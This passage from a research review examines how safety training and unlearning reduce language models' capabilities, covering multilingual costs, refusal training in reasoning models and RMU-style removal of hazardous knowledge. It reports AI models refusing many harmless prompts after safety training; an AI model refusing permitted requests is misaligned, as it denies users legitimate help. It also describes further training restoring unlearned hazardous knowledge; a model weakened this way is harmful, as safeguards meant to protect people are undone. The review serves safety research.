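| Gemma 3 | 17.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3 | 57.4 | 47.1 |

Yoon and colleagues call the copy's win rate the "safety cost". It is clearly higher for people who use other languages than for English speakers in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but the gap almost vanishes in Llama 3.3 and reverses in Qwen3. Their conclusion that the cost is consistently higher for people who use other languages is therefore too strong.

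A win rate below 50 means the judge usually preferred the original model to the altered copy. Gemma 3's original won most of the time in English and, by a smaller margin, in the other languages, partly because altering the copies made them slightly worse in general. On ordinary tests in several languages, Gemma 3's copy averaged 62.2 and the original 66.0. The win rates therefore can't be used to measure how much usefulness safety training removes overall, but they are better evidence of differences between languages.

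For the two models with a clear gap, that evidence holds up fairly well. On requests that didn't look suspicious, Gemma 3's gap shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's shrank from 10.9 to almost zero. This suggests the gap comes mostly from how the models treat suspicious-looking prompts and only partly from a weaker grasp of the other languages. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, about 70 percent of the gap remained. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the AI judge on which answer was better about nine times in ten when neither called a tie.

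On the easier sets of prompts, refusals were too rare to explain most of the copies' wins. When both versions answered, the judge's most common reason for preferring one was that it gave more practical steps or covered more of the subject. Counting refusals would not detect this kind of loss, and most users would not notice it because they see only one answer.

Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's reversed result to its safety training, which they say often fails to take effect outside English. Their figures support this only weakly, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7 percent of harmful prompts in English and 3.5 to 10.2 percent in the other languages.

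In a smaller experiment that avoided altered copies, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on the same 60,000 instructions. One version also received 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the other received 20,000 safety examples in English. On suspicious-looking but harmless prompts, the version without safety training won 57.9 percent of the time in English and an average of 41.6 percent in four other languages. The loss from safety training was in English, probably because the safety examples were in English. Together with the mixed results for the larger models, this suggests that which languages lose performance depends on a developer's choice of training data.

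Developers are also changing how they train models to handle risky requests. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal to replace outright refusals with "safe-completions", an approach based on whether the answer itself is safe. They also cite evidence that safety training can weaken reasoning models. Better-targeted refusals might not reverse that loss.

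## Refusal training in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In 2025, researchers found that teaching one of these models to refuse harmful requests could reduce its average accuracy in mathematics and science by almost half. Other groups have since avoided most of that loss by changing the training examples or limiting how training can alter the weights. Some loss often remains, mainly in the smallest models.

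### Why safety training usually comes second

Developers often start with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. Training it to reason can weaken those refusals, so they then train it to refuse again. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the weakening in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model derived from the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct. They asked both models 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset and had another AI model judge the answers. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of the questions and the reasoning model to 60.4 percent.

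Protecting the original refusals during reasoning training would be simpler, but *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that the usual protections don't suit it. Filtering out harmful examples doesn't help, because reasoning datasets contain hardly any. Restricting changes to the weights often fails too, because learning to reason takes larger changes than learning to follow instructions.

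Training a model on harmless mathematics can make it less safe, though it does not always do so. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, then fulfilled about twice as many harmful requests as before. A simple classifier using their activations could still identify the harmful requests with 98 percent accuracy, so the models had kept the information they needed to refuse. The same pattern did not appear in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model or in two small models from other companies.

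The order matters because each stage of training adjusts the weights to suit its own examples and can weaken what the model learned earlier. When safety training comes last, it can weaken reasoning. Huang and colleagues based their procedure on the one the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, whose final stage aimed to both improve safety and refine reasoning. Their simplified version used only safety examples, which makes it a harsher test of whether reasoning survives.

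A developer can also teach safe behavior during pretraining by adding synthetic examples to the data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, this had only a marginal effect on general capability and worked alongside later safety training.

### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues trained all of s1.1-32B's weights on five passes through 1,000 safety examples. They compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. SafeChain includes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. They tested the model on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

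| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

Average accuracy fell by 7.09 points with SafeChain and by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal also made the model far safer. Its accuracy loss is much too large to be chance, since the model solved 214 fewer problems on MATH500 alone. The loss from SafeChain is less certain, amounting to three problems on AIME24.

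Two other reasoning models derived from the same chat model gave similar results on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek32B's score from 55.56 to 40.40 and LIMO32B's from 49.49 to 34.85, while harmful answers fell to 6.3 and 1.2 percent, respectively. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only 1 point, but it reduced harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. It lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points without making the model safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. If there were a simple trade-off between safety and reasoning, LIMO32B should have become safer as its score fell.

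Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they used only two sets of examples and one training method, which isn't enough to establish that. They also suggested a narrower explanation, that DeepSeek32B may have lost little from training on the SafeChain examples because a DeepSeek model had written them and they resembled its own writing.

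The short, nearly identical thoughts in DirectRefusal could also explain much of the damage, since training on a thousand of them may teach a model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. After DirectRefusal, DeepSeek32B scored exactly the same as the chat model, as one might expect if it had stopped reasoning at length. Shorter reasoning can't be the full explanation, because s1.1-32B ended up well below the chat model on MATH500.

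### Rewriting the examples in the model's own style

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) tested the idea that unfamiliar examples cause the damage. The group included *Safety Tax*'s first author. In their method, DGR, they had the model rewrite the reasoning and then the answer of each safety example in its own words. They kept the original text if the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) or contained comments on the rewriting task. Then they trained the model on the resulting examples.

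They tested three sets of examples on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers to 38.3 percent of harmful prompts.

| Examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
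| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting the examples recovered 77 percent of the loss from DirectRefusal, 58 percent from R1-ACT and 20 percent from STAR-1, but the model still ended up 9 to 16 points below where it started. In s1.1-32B, the reasoning score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original DirectRefusal examples and to 60.1 with the rewritten ones.

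Rewriting DirectRefusal mostly preserved safety but weakened it against prompts designed to get around refusals. On WildJailbreak, a test of such prompts, the share of safe answers fell from 98.8 to 91.2 percent in the 7B model and from 91.6 to 82.0 percent in the 32B model.

Xie and colleagues also report that the loss of reasoning increased with a "distribution shift", which they measured by comparing the model's answers to the MATH500 problems before and after safety training. Two of their four similarity measures count shared words and phrases, and the other two compare meaning. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, similarity fell and accuracy dropped from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. When they kept the number at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples, similarity rose and accuracy climbed from 29.0 to 66.4 percent.

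This measures how much the model's answers changed, not how far the training examples were from its style. It is also close to measuring the damage itself, since a model that stops reasoning about mathematics will write different answers and get more of them wrong, whatever the cause. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the examples and accuracy changed with them. But rewriting also replaces a thousand copies of one short thought with more varied text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of unfamiliar style and repetition.

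The exact figures also need some caution. Training on 600 original examples gave 16.4 percent accuracy in one experiment and 29.0 percent in the other, though the condition looks the same in both. The tests also cut the model off after 5,000 tokens, so a model could lose points by thinking for too long. That may be why s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4.

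Another of their experiments suggests that refusal training doesn't need to change the model much. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe answers from 38.3 to 89.3 percent. The model must already have had most of what it needed to refuse, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that models still register harmful requests after they stop refusing them. But the ten examples didn't teach it when to refuse, and it answered only about half of a set of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

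### Limiting the change to the weights

If refusing takes so little, a developer could try to restrict the training itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction. For a table of weights W, the new table is

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows and α sets the size of the correction. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 1, B and A contain 8,192 numbers between them, and every row of the correction is a multiple of a single row. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that ordinary training on refusals changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions, far more than they thought refusing required.

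Training three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights on the DirectRefusal examples, using LoRA with r = 1, made them about as safe as ordinary training did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. The 14B model did slightly worse in programming and the 8B model slightly worse on AIME24, while the 7B model improved across the benchmarks. Training on the same kind of examples had lowered s1.1-32B's score by 30.91 points, so unfamiliar data can't be the only cause of the damage, and the way the developer updates the weights also matters.

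Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory explains when LoRA should work. In a simplified model, the loss on the old skill is at most

C × (extra directions in the correction) / (effective number of directions in the old skill)

where C is roughly the error of a model that has forgotten the skill completely. With one extra direction, the loss could reach 83 percent of C for a skill with 1.2 effective directions, but less than 1 percent for a skill with 118.5. Reasoning is complex and presumably uses many directions. However, the proof assumes that the old skill and the new one lie at right angles, so it can't tell us whether safety and reasoning overlap in a real model.

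LoRA did not give a good balance when used to train a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which was tested on following instructions. The paper presents this as support for the theory, since following instructions is probably a simpler skill than reasoning. But the model was much smaller than the other three, which could equally explain the result.

Other groups have had mixed results with LoRA. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used it with DirectRefusal on Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell by only 0.2 points, but its harmful answers on one test fell only from 38.2 to 33.1 percent, and it began refusing a third of harmless prompts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, 2025) argue that plain LoRA struggles because the directions for safety are entangled with unrelated concepts.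 They started the correction from internal features that distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones. Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, then gave safe answers up to 99.6 percent of the time, 7.4 points more than with ordinary training.

Xie and colleagues used a version of LoRA to train the 7B model on their rewritten examples. The model then gave safe answers to 98.7 percent of harmful prompts and averaged 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above its original 57.8. When they used the same method with the original DirectRefusal text, the model's scores on all three safety tests didn't change, so the training apparently had no effect. The run with rewritten examples is the clearest example here of refusal training with no measured loss of reasoning, though it covers only one small model and four benchmarks.

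### Why a model's own outputs do less damage

Research on forgetting gives a reason to expect Xie and colleagues' result. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to label pictures of digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as the label for an even number, so a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Training the network on an arbitrary choice among the correct labels made it forget much of an older task, recognizing pictures of clothing. It forgot less when it chose its own answers and was rewarded for any correct one, because it could keep most of its existing behavior. Refusals are similar in that a model can decline a request in many ways, and training on a fixed set of examples imposes one of them.

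Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the old and new networks on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 percent in language models. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores in the DGR study, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change on the new task and the damage on different ones. Training on fixed labels caused even less forgetting than training on rewards when they picked the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers. But they tested language models on new skills in mathematics, science and tool use, so applying the result to refusals is an extrapolation.

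Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that training a model on examples it wrote once, before training started, still caused more forgetting than rewarding its answers as it learned. Replacing those examples with fresh ones at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting. DGR rewrites its examples only once, so one would expect some loss to remain.

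*ThinkSafe* also creates its training examples once. Lee and colleagues told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the answers that a safety filter accepted, and trained the model on them without the instruction. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared this with their own method, OPSA, which uses new answers throughout training. The model writes an answer, and a frozen copy that has received a safety instruction computes probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's.

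The two sets of probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens of an answer, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here". OPSA therefore mainly changes the part of the answer that determines whether the model complies. Ordinary training on examples weights every token equally, including hundreds that have little to do with refusing.

Across five reasoning models, average scores in mathematics, science and programming fell by 4.5 points with SafeChain, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. With OPSA, scores on both mathematics tests fell in all five models, but gains in programming made up for much of the loss. On MATH500, the smallest model fell from 75.7 to 64.1, while the largest Qwen3 model fell only from 97.0 to 96.4. The largest Qwen3 model's rate of harmful answers on one test dropped from 35.7 to 1.8 percent.

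### Rewarding safe reasoning

The method in *SAVeR²* rewards the model for its own answers to harmful prompts. Another AI model checks whether the chain of thought assesses the request's safety and agrees with the answer, whether any harmful content appears, and whether the answer offers something useful. The training mixes in reasoning problems with checkable answers and adjusts each safety update so that it doesn't directly oppose the reasoning update.

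| DeepSeek reasoning model | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.98 | 82.66 | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| 7B | 44.03 | 92.80 | 65.50 | 64.82 |
| 14B | 65.80 | 94.28 | 73.35 | 73.84 |

The average scores are nearly the same, but the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73. Training without the reasoning problems lowered it further, to 30.13. Gains from the reasoning problems could also hide a loss from the safety training, much as practice from repeated testing could hide a loss in lobotomy patients. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same reasoning problems without any safety examples.

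The training also increased unnecessary refusals. The 7B version with these safety scores refused 48 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 5 percent for the original model. Adding harmless prompts to the training cut this to 22 percent and lowered average safety on two tests only from 99.0 to 96.1 percent.

### A conflict or a fault in the training?

Most of the reasoning loss in *Safety Tax* seems to come from how the models were trained. Rewriting the examples or using a smaller correction to the weights made models similarly safe while keeping much of their accuracy, so refusing harmful requests doesn't inherently require giving up 31 points of reasoning. The data isn't the only cause, since LoRA preserved reasoning with the original DirectRefusal examples.

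There is some evidence that reasoning and refusal conflict slightly. In the two models that reasoning training made less safe, Zhu and colleagues found that the internal directions for correct reasoning and for refusal pointed slightly against each other, with an average cosine of about −0.13. Squaring that gives a tax rate of about 0.017 in Young's theory, which means a developer would keep 99 percent of the safety gain even if the edit left reasoning unchanged. The calculation is rough, because Zhu and colleagues rescaled the activations before measuring the angle. But they also restored safety in both models by penalizing movement along the refusal direction during reasoning training, and reasoning benchmark scores held up.

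The better methods still cause some losses, which are usually largest in small models, as expected if crowding causes part of the interference. Larger models might therefore lose less, but there is little evidence on them. The largest model in these experiments is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29 after the training in *SAVeR²*, but MMLU doesn't test whether a model can still work through a long proof.

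## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so someone who gets around the refusals can still use it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. In 2024, researchers used it to cut one model's score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, not far above guessing. The model's MMLU score fell by only one point, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing. Later studies also found the worst damage in subjects close to the one targeted. Much of the removed knowledge can return with further training. Of the methods that remove knowledge more durably, some badly damage general capability, but others seem not to.

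### Gradient ascent

Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data would stop a model from learning it, but that is no help to a developer whose model is already trained. The simplest alternative is to run training backwards. A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it, and its loss on a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token T)]

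where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower L. Gradient ascent changes them to raise L on the forget set, the texts whose influence the developer wants to remove:

new weights = old weights + η × (gradient of L on the forget set)

The gradient is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Ordinary training uses the same rule with a minus sign.

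The loss L has no maximum. A token with a probability of one in two adds 0.69 to the sum, one in a thousand adds 6.9 and one in a million adds 13.8. The algorithm can therefore keep raising the loss long after the model has lost the ability to produce the text, and each step changes weights that other knowledge depends on. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) recounts that gradient ascent worked in smaller models but that preserving the usefulness of larger ones was difficult.

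One remedy is to add a retain set, which contains text the model should still handle well, and minimize

−(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. Another is to make the forgetting term level off. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does this by treating the forget set as answers that a person rejected. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, replaces L with c × tanh(L/c), which can never exceed c. If c is 5, then by the time L reaches 20, the push on the weights is about 0.1 percent of what it would be without the cap.

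### RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worked on the model's activations instead of its predictions. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer:

1. Choose a random direction u and keep it fixed.
2. Feed the model hazardous text and measure how far its activations are from c × u, where c is a large number.
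3. Feed it ordinary text and measure how far its activations are from those of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. Adjust the weights in three layers to make both distances smaller.

In symbols, with M(t) for the activations at token t,

forget loss = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

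Unlike plain gradient ascent, this gives training a stopping point, because the forget loss is zero once the activations reach c × u. The direction of u hardly matters. Li and colleagues found that RMU works mainly by making the activations very large, which later layers process poorly.

They used Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text, or retain set. They also collected general biology papers to protect biology knowledge, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, since similar text could reteach the model some of the hazardous material. As a result, very little in the training protected the subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge.

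### What RMU removed in 2024

To measure hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover topics close to dangerous knowledge, because publishing the most dangerous details would be a risk. The researchers kept 122 more sensitive biology questions private. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the more sensitive ones.

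"The WMDP Benchmark" applies the unlearning method RMU to biology and cybersecurity knowledge in three open models. It does not apply RMU to chemistry because it was unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
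| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

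This was a large improvement on earlier methods such as LLMU, which relied partly on gradient ascent. LLMU lowered Zephyr's hazardous biology score by only 4 points but its MMLU score by 13. Zephyr's conversation rating fell from 7.33 to 1.00 after LLMU, compared with 7.10 after RMU.

But guessing earns 25 percent on these tests, so Zephyr and Yi lost essentially all the virology knowledge the tests could measure. As in the earlier invented chemistry example, losing a single subject hardly changes the overall MMLU score. Li and colleagues wanted to remove expert virology and keep general biology. The MMLU questions are introductory, so RMU removed too much by the researchers' own standard. The loss in computer security matters too, because people who defend networks need that knowledge as much as attackers do.

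Newer studies test for this kind of loss directly. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests models on the target, hazardous biology, and on subjects increasingly far from it: virology, general biology, and subjects outside science and technology. It then takes the harmonic mean of the share of the hazardous biology score that was removed and the share of the virology score that was kept, which is low if either share is low. Zephyr's RMU result scores about 0.50 on this measure. Cutting the hazardous biology score to 25 percent with no loss in virology would score 0.76.

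### How the damage spreads

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the damage from unlearning at different distances from the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They removed each set from two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three methods. They tested every edited model on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

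Su and colleagues mainly measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones. The ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before it is 1 if perplexity hasn't changed. For Llama with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
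|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

On average, perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on other topics in all six combinations of model and method. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost 13-fold, while NPO and the third method raised forget-set perplexity by at most 65 percent in either model.

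The damage declined less gradually with distance from the forget set when measured by accuracy than by perplexity ratios. Accuracy fell 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics, so distant topics were affected almost as much as neighboring ones. This was also a poor tradeoff, since the model could still answer more than half of the questions about the material it was supposed to forget.

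Plain gradient ascent uses no retain set, which probably explains much of the damage to distant subjects. Su and colleagues didn't test RMU, which did much less damage to distant subjects in the WMDP study but still wiped out virology, a close subject. The choice of method therefore seems to matter more for distant subjects than for close ones.

Ko and colleagues looked for losses that standard tests miss, which they call knowledge holes. A hole is a sensible question, with an answer outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They generated harmless questions about keywords from hazardous texts. On 75.2 percent of these questions, unlearned models gave answers that another AI model rated 1 out of 10, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

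For unrelated subjects the figure was 98.7 percent, but Ko and colleagues had trained a question-writing model to find prompts that the unlearned model would fail, then kept the worst failures. The result shows that such failures exist far from the target. It provides almost no evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one. When they added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again, new failures appeared elsewhere.

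### Predicting the damage beforehand

A developer would rather know about such damage before running the procedure. Su and colleagues tried to predict it from the texts alone. They expressed the damage to any other set of passages as

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on those passages) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A value of 0 means no damage to the passages, and 1 means as much damage as to the target. Based on the averages in the table, the value is about 0.78 for passages on the same topic and 0.52 for passages on other topics.

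They gave statistical models 80 facts about each pair of texts, such as their length, their range of vocabulary and the distance between their average meanings. These models had no access to the unlearned model or any measurement of it. The distance between meanings was the most informative, and the damage was greater when the texts were closer in meaning. This fits the finding by Prieto and colleagues that related words end up with similar directions inside a small network.

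On a topic the predictors had never seen, the best of three explained between 58 and 89 percent of the variation in damage, depending on the model and the unlearning method. That is impressive for a forecast, but a developer wouldn't know beforehand which predictor would be best. For Qwen with gradient ascent, the best explained 75 percent and the worst 26 percent. The reported rank correlations are also hard to reconcile. They reach 0.93 for gradient ascent in one analysis, but the figure is 0.54 in a control experiment on Llama that apparently used the same procedure. For now, such a forecast could help a developer decide where to test or which text to add to the retain set, but they would still have to measure the damage afterwards.

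### Erasing dogs, horses and castles

Overlap between two concepts is easier to examine in an image-generating model. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) erased five concepts, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion. After erasing "horse", for example, they checked whether the model could still draw a donkey or a zebra.

They estimated each concept's overlap with its neighbors, κ, from 50 samples of the model's activations. κ is the share of those samples that lie at least as close to a neighbor's activation as the concept's own activations typically lie to one another. They measured the harm with a score called neighbor preservation. The edited model draws the neighboring concepts, and an image classifier checks whether each picture matches the prompt. The score is scaled so that the original model's success rate equals 100.

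The table gives the results for STEREO, an aggressive erasure method.

| Erased concept | Overlap κ | Neighbor preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

If overlap had no effect, five concepts would fall into this exact order only once in 120 times. But the neighbors of "dog" were puppy, Labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs, so erasing "dog" should also stop the model from drawing them. Several neighbors of "horse", such as mare and stallion, are horses too, whereas cathedral, a neighbor of "castle", is not a castle. Part of the measured harm is therefore successful erasure, which inflates the contrast between dogs and castles.

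The method mattered at least as much as the overlap. Even for castles, STEREO removed two-thirds of the model's ability to draw the neighboring concepts. A gentler method called TRUST suppressed 94.2 percent of direct requests for the erased concept and kept neighbor preservation at 76.4, averaged over the five concepts. None of the 13 methods scored both above 90 percent on suppression and above 80 on neighbor preservation. When Wang and colleagues tried four of the 13 methods on five more concepts, average neighbor preservation fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

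They also prove a lower bound on the harm:

average change in other concepts' activations ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / S

Here ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, and S is a limit on how sharply the pictures can change as the activations change. Raising κ from 0.27 to 0.89 makes the minimum change 3.3 times as large. The minimum is zero only if the concepts don't overlap or the erasure fails.

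This apparent proof that collateral damage is inevitable depends on strong assumptions. Wang and colleagues measure overlap at one layer, and two concepts that look alike there may be easy to tell apart at another. They need a further assumption to infer the share of other concepts affected from the share of the target that overlaps. The bound also applies to changes in activations, which don't always make the picture worse. Young's theory of the alignment tax leads to a more hopeful conclusion, because under it a developer can choose a direction of change that avoids affecting the ability they want to keep. A better test of either theory would deliberately vary the entanglement during training.

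### Protecting the closest neighbors

Ronchetti's method applies much the same idea as Young's theory. It first records the activations that harmless questions produce, choosing questions that closely resemble the hazardous ones, such as how to repair a software flaw as opposed to how to exploit it. It then finds the main directions, V, that account for 95 percent of the variation in those activations. If the edit would add ΔW to a table of weights, the method adds this instead:

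ΔW × (I − VVᵀ)

The part in brackets removes anything lying along the protected directions, so an activation made up only of those directions passes through the edited layer exactly as before. In four models with 3 to 4 billion weights, the protected directions took up an average of 8 percent of the dimensions in the layers Ronchetti edited, which in theory left plenty of room for the edit.

After unlearning, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9 percent of hazardous requests, down from 22.5 percent, and still answered every matched harmless question correctly. The same method reduced Gemma-3-4B's compliance only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. A one-step version lowered Gemma's score on WMDP cybersecurity from 41.1 to 39.1 percent, leaving nearly all of the hazardous knowledge in place, and lowered Granite's from 38.4 to 31.5 percent. Protecting related harmless knowledge this strictly can evidently protect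 the hazardous knowledge too. Qwen's result is encouraging, but it measures compliance rather than how much hazardous knowledge remains.

The tradeoff RMU achieved in 2024 could also be improved. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that two small models scored lower on hazardous biology and cybersecurity after its method than after RMU, and slightly higher on MMLU.

### Loss that follows from the definition

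Suppose a developer has to delete certain training texts because of a copyright ruling. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "unlearning" should cover only tasks of this kind. The result should be approximately indistinguishable from a model that someone trained from scratch without those texts. Some loss of ability can follow directly from this definition:

required loss = average score of models trained on everything − average score of models trained without the deleted texts

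The formula uses averages because training is partly random. If the model could learn a skill only from the deleted texts, the required loss is greater than zero.

Their example is a developer who, without permission, trains a model on mathematical solutions that a rival's model wrote. Suppose this raises the model's score on new problems from 76 to 80. Proper unlearning should return the score to 76. A model that can no longer repeat the solutions but still scores 80 has kept what it learned from them. One that scores 70 has needlessly lost 6 points.

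The argument is sound, and it shows that no method can always delete data without losing ability. But it is close to being true by definition, and it doesn't establish how large the loss must be. Large training sets contain a lot of repetition, so a model that never saw a few thousand virology papers might have learned almost as much biology from other sources. Deleting data could also improve the model, for instance if the deleted texts were sabotaged examples that made it worse. And if a skill came only from the deleted texts, one could say that it was part of the target, so losing it isn't collateral damage.

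The argument also doesn't apply to most unlearning for safety. Yoon and colleagues classify the WMDP task as suppressing a capability, because the developer specifies what the model should be unable to do rather than which texts it should never have seen. The developer can therefore keep any harmless skill the model gained from hazardous texts. A model retrained without those texts would meet the definition perfectly but could still be unsafe, because it may answer a dangerous question if the same facts appear elsewhere in its training data.

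### Does deeper removal cost more?

Li and colleagues suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. Simple classifiers could extract hardly any of the hazardous knowledge from the model's activations, which suggested that the knowledge was gone, but further training restored it.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* that ordinary further training can undo most of RMU's effect. RMU lowered a Qwen3.5 model's hazardous biology score from 83.2 to 44.1 percent, but further training raised it to 78.3, recovering 87 percent of the loss. The small fall in MMLU in 2024 therefore came from making knowledge hard to use, and doesn't show how much general capability a model would lose if that knowledge were permanently removed.

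The most worrying evidence comes from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which compared six methods on how much knowledge they removed, how well the removal lasted and how much ability the model kept. None did well on all three. In Llama-3.1-8B, a method called PALU scored 93.0 percent for forgetting and 87.1 percent for resistance to recovery, but the model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by half.

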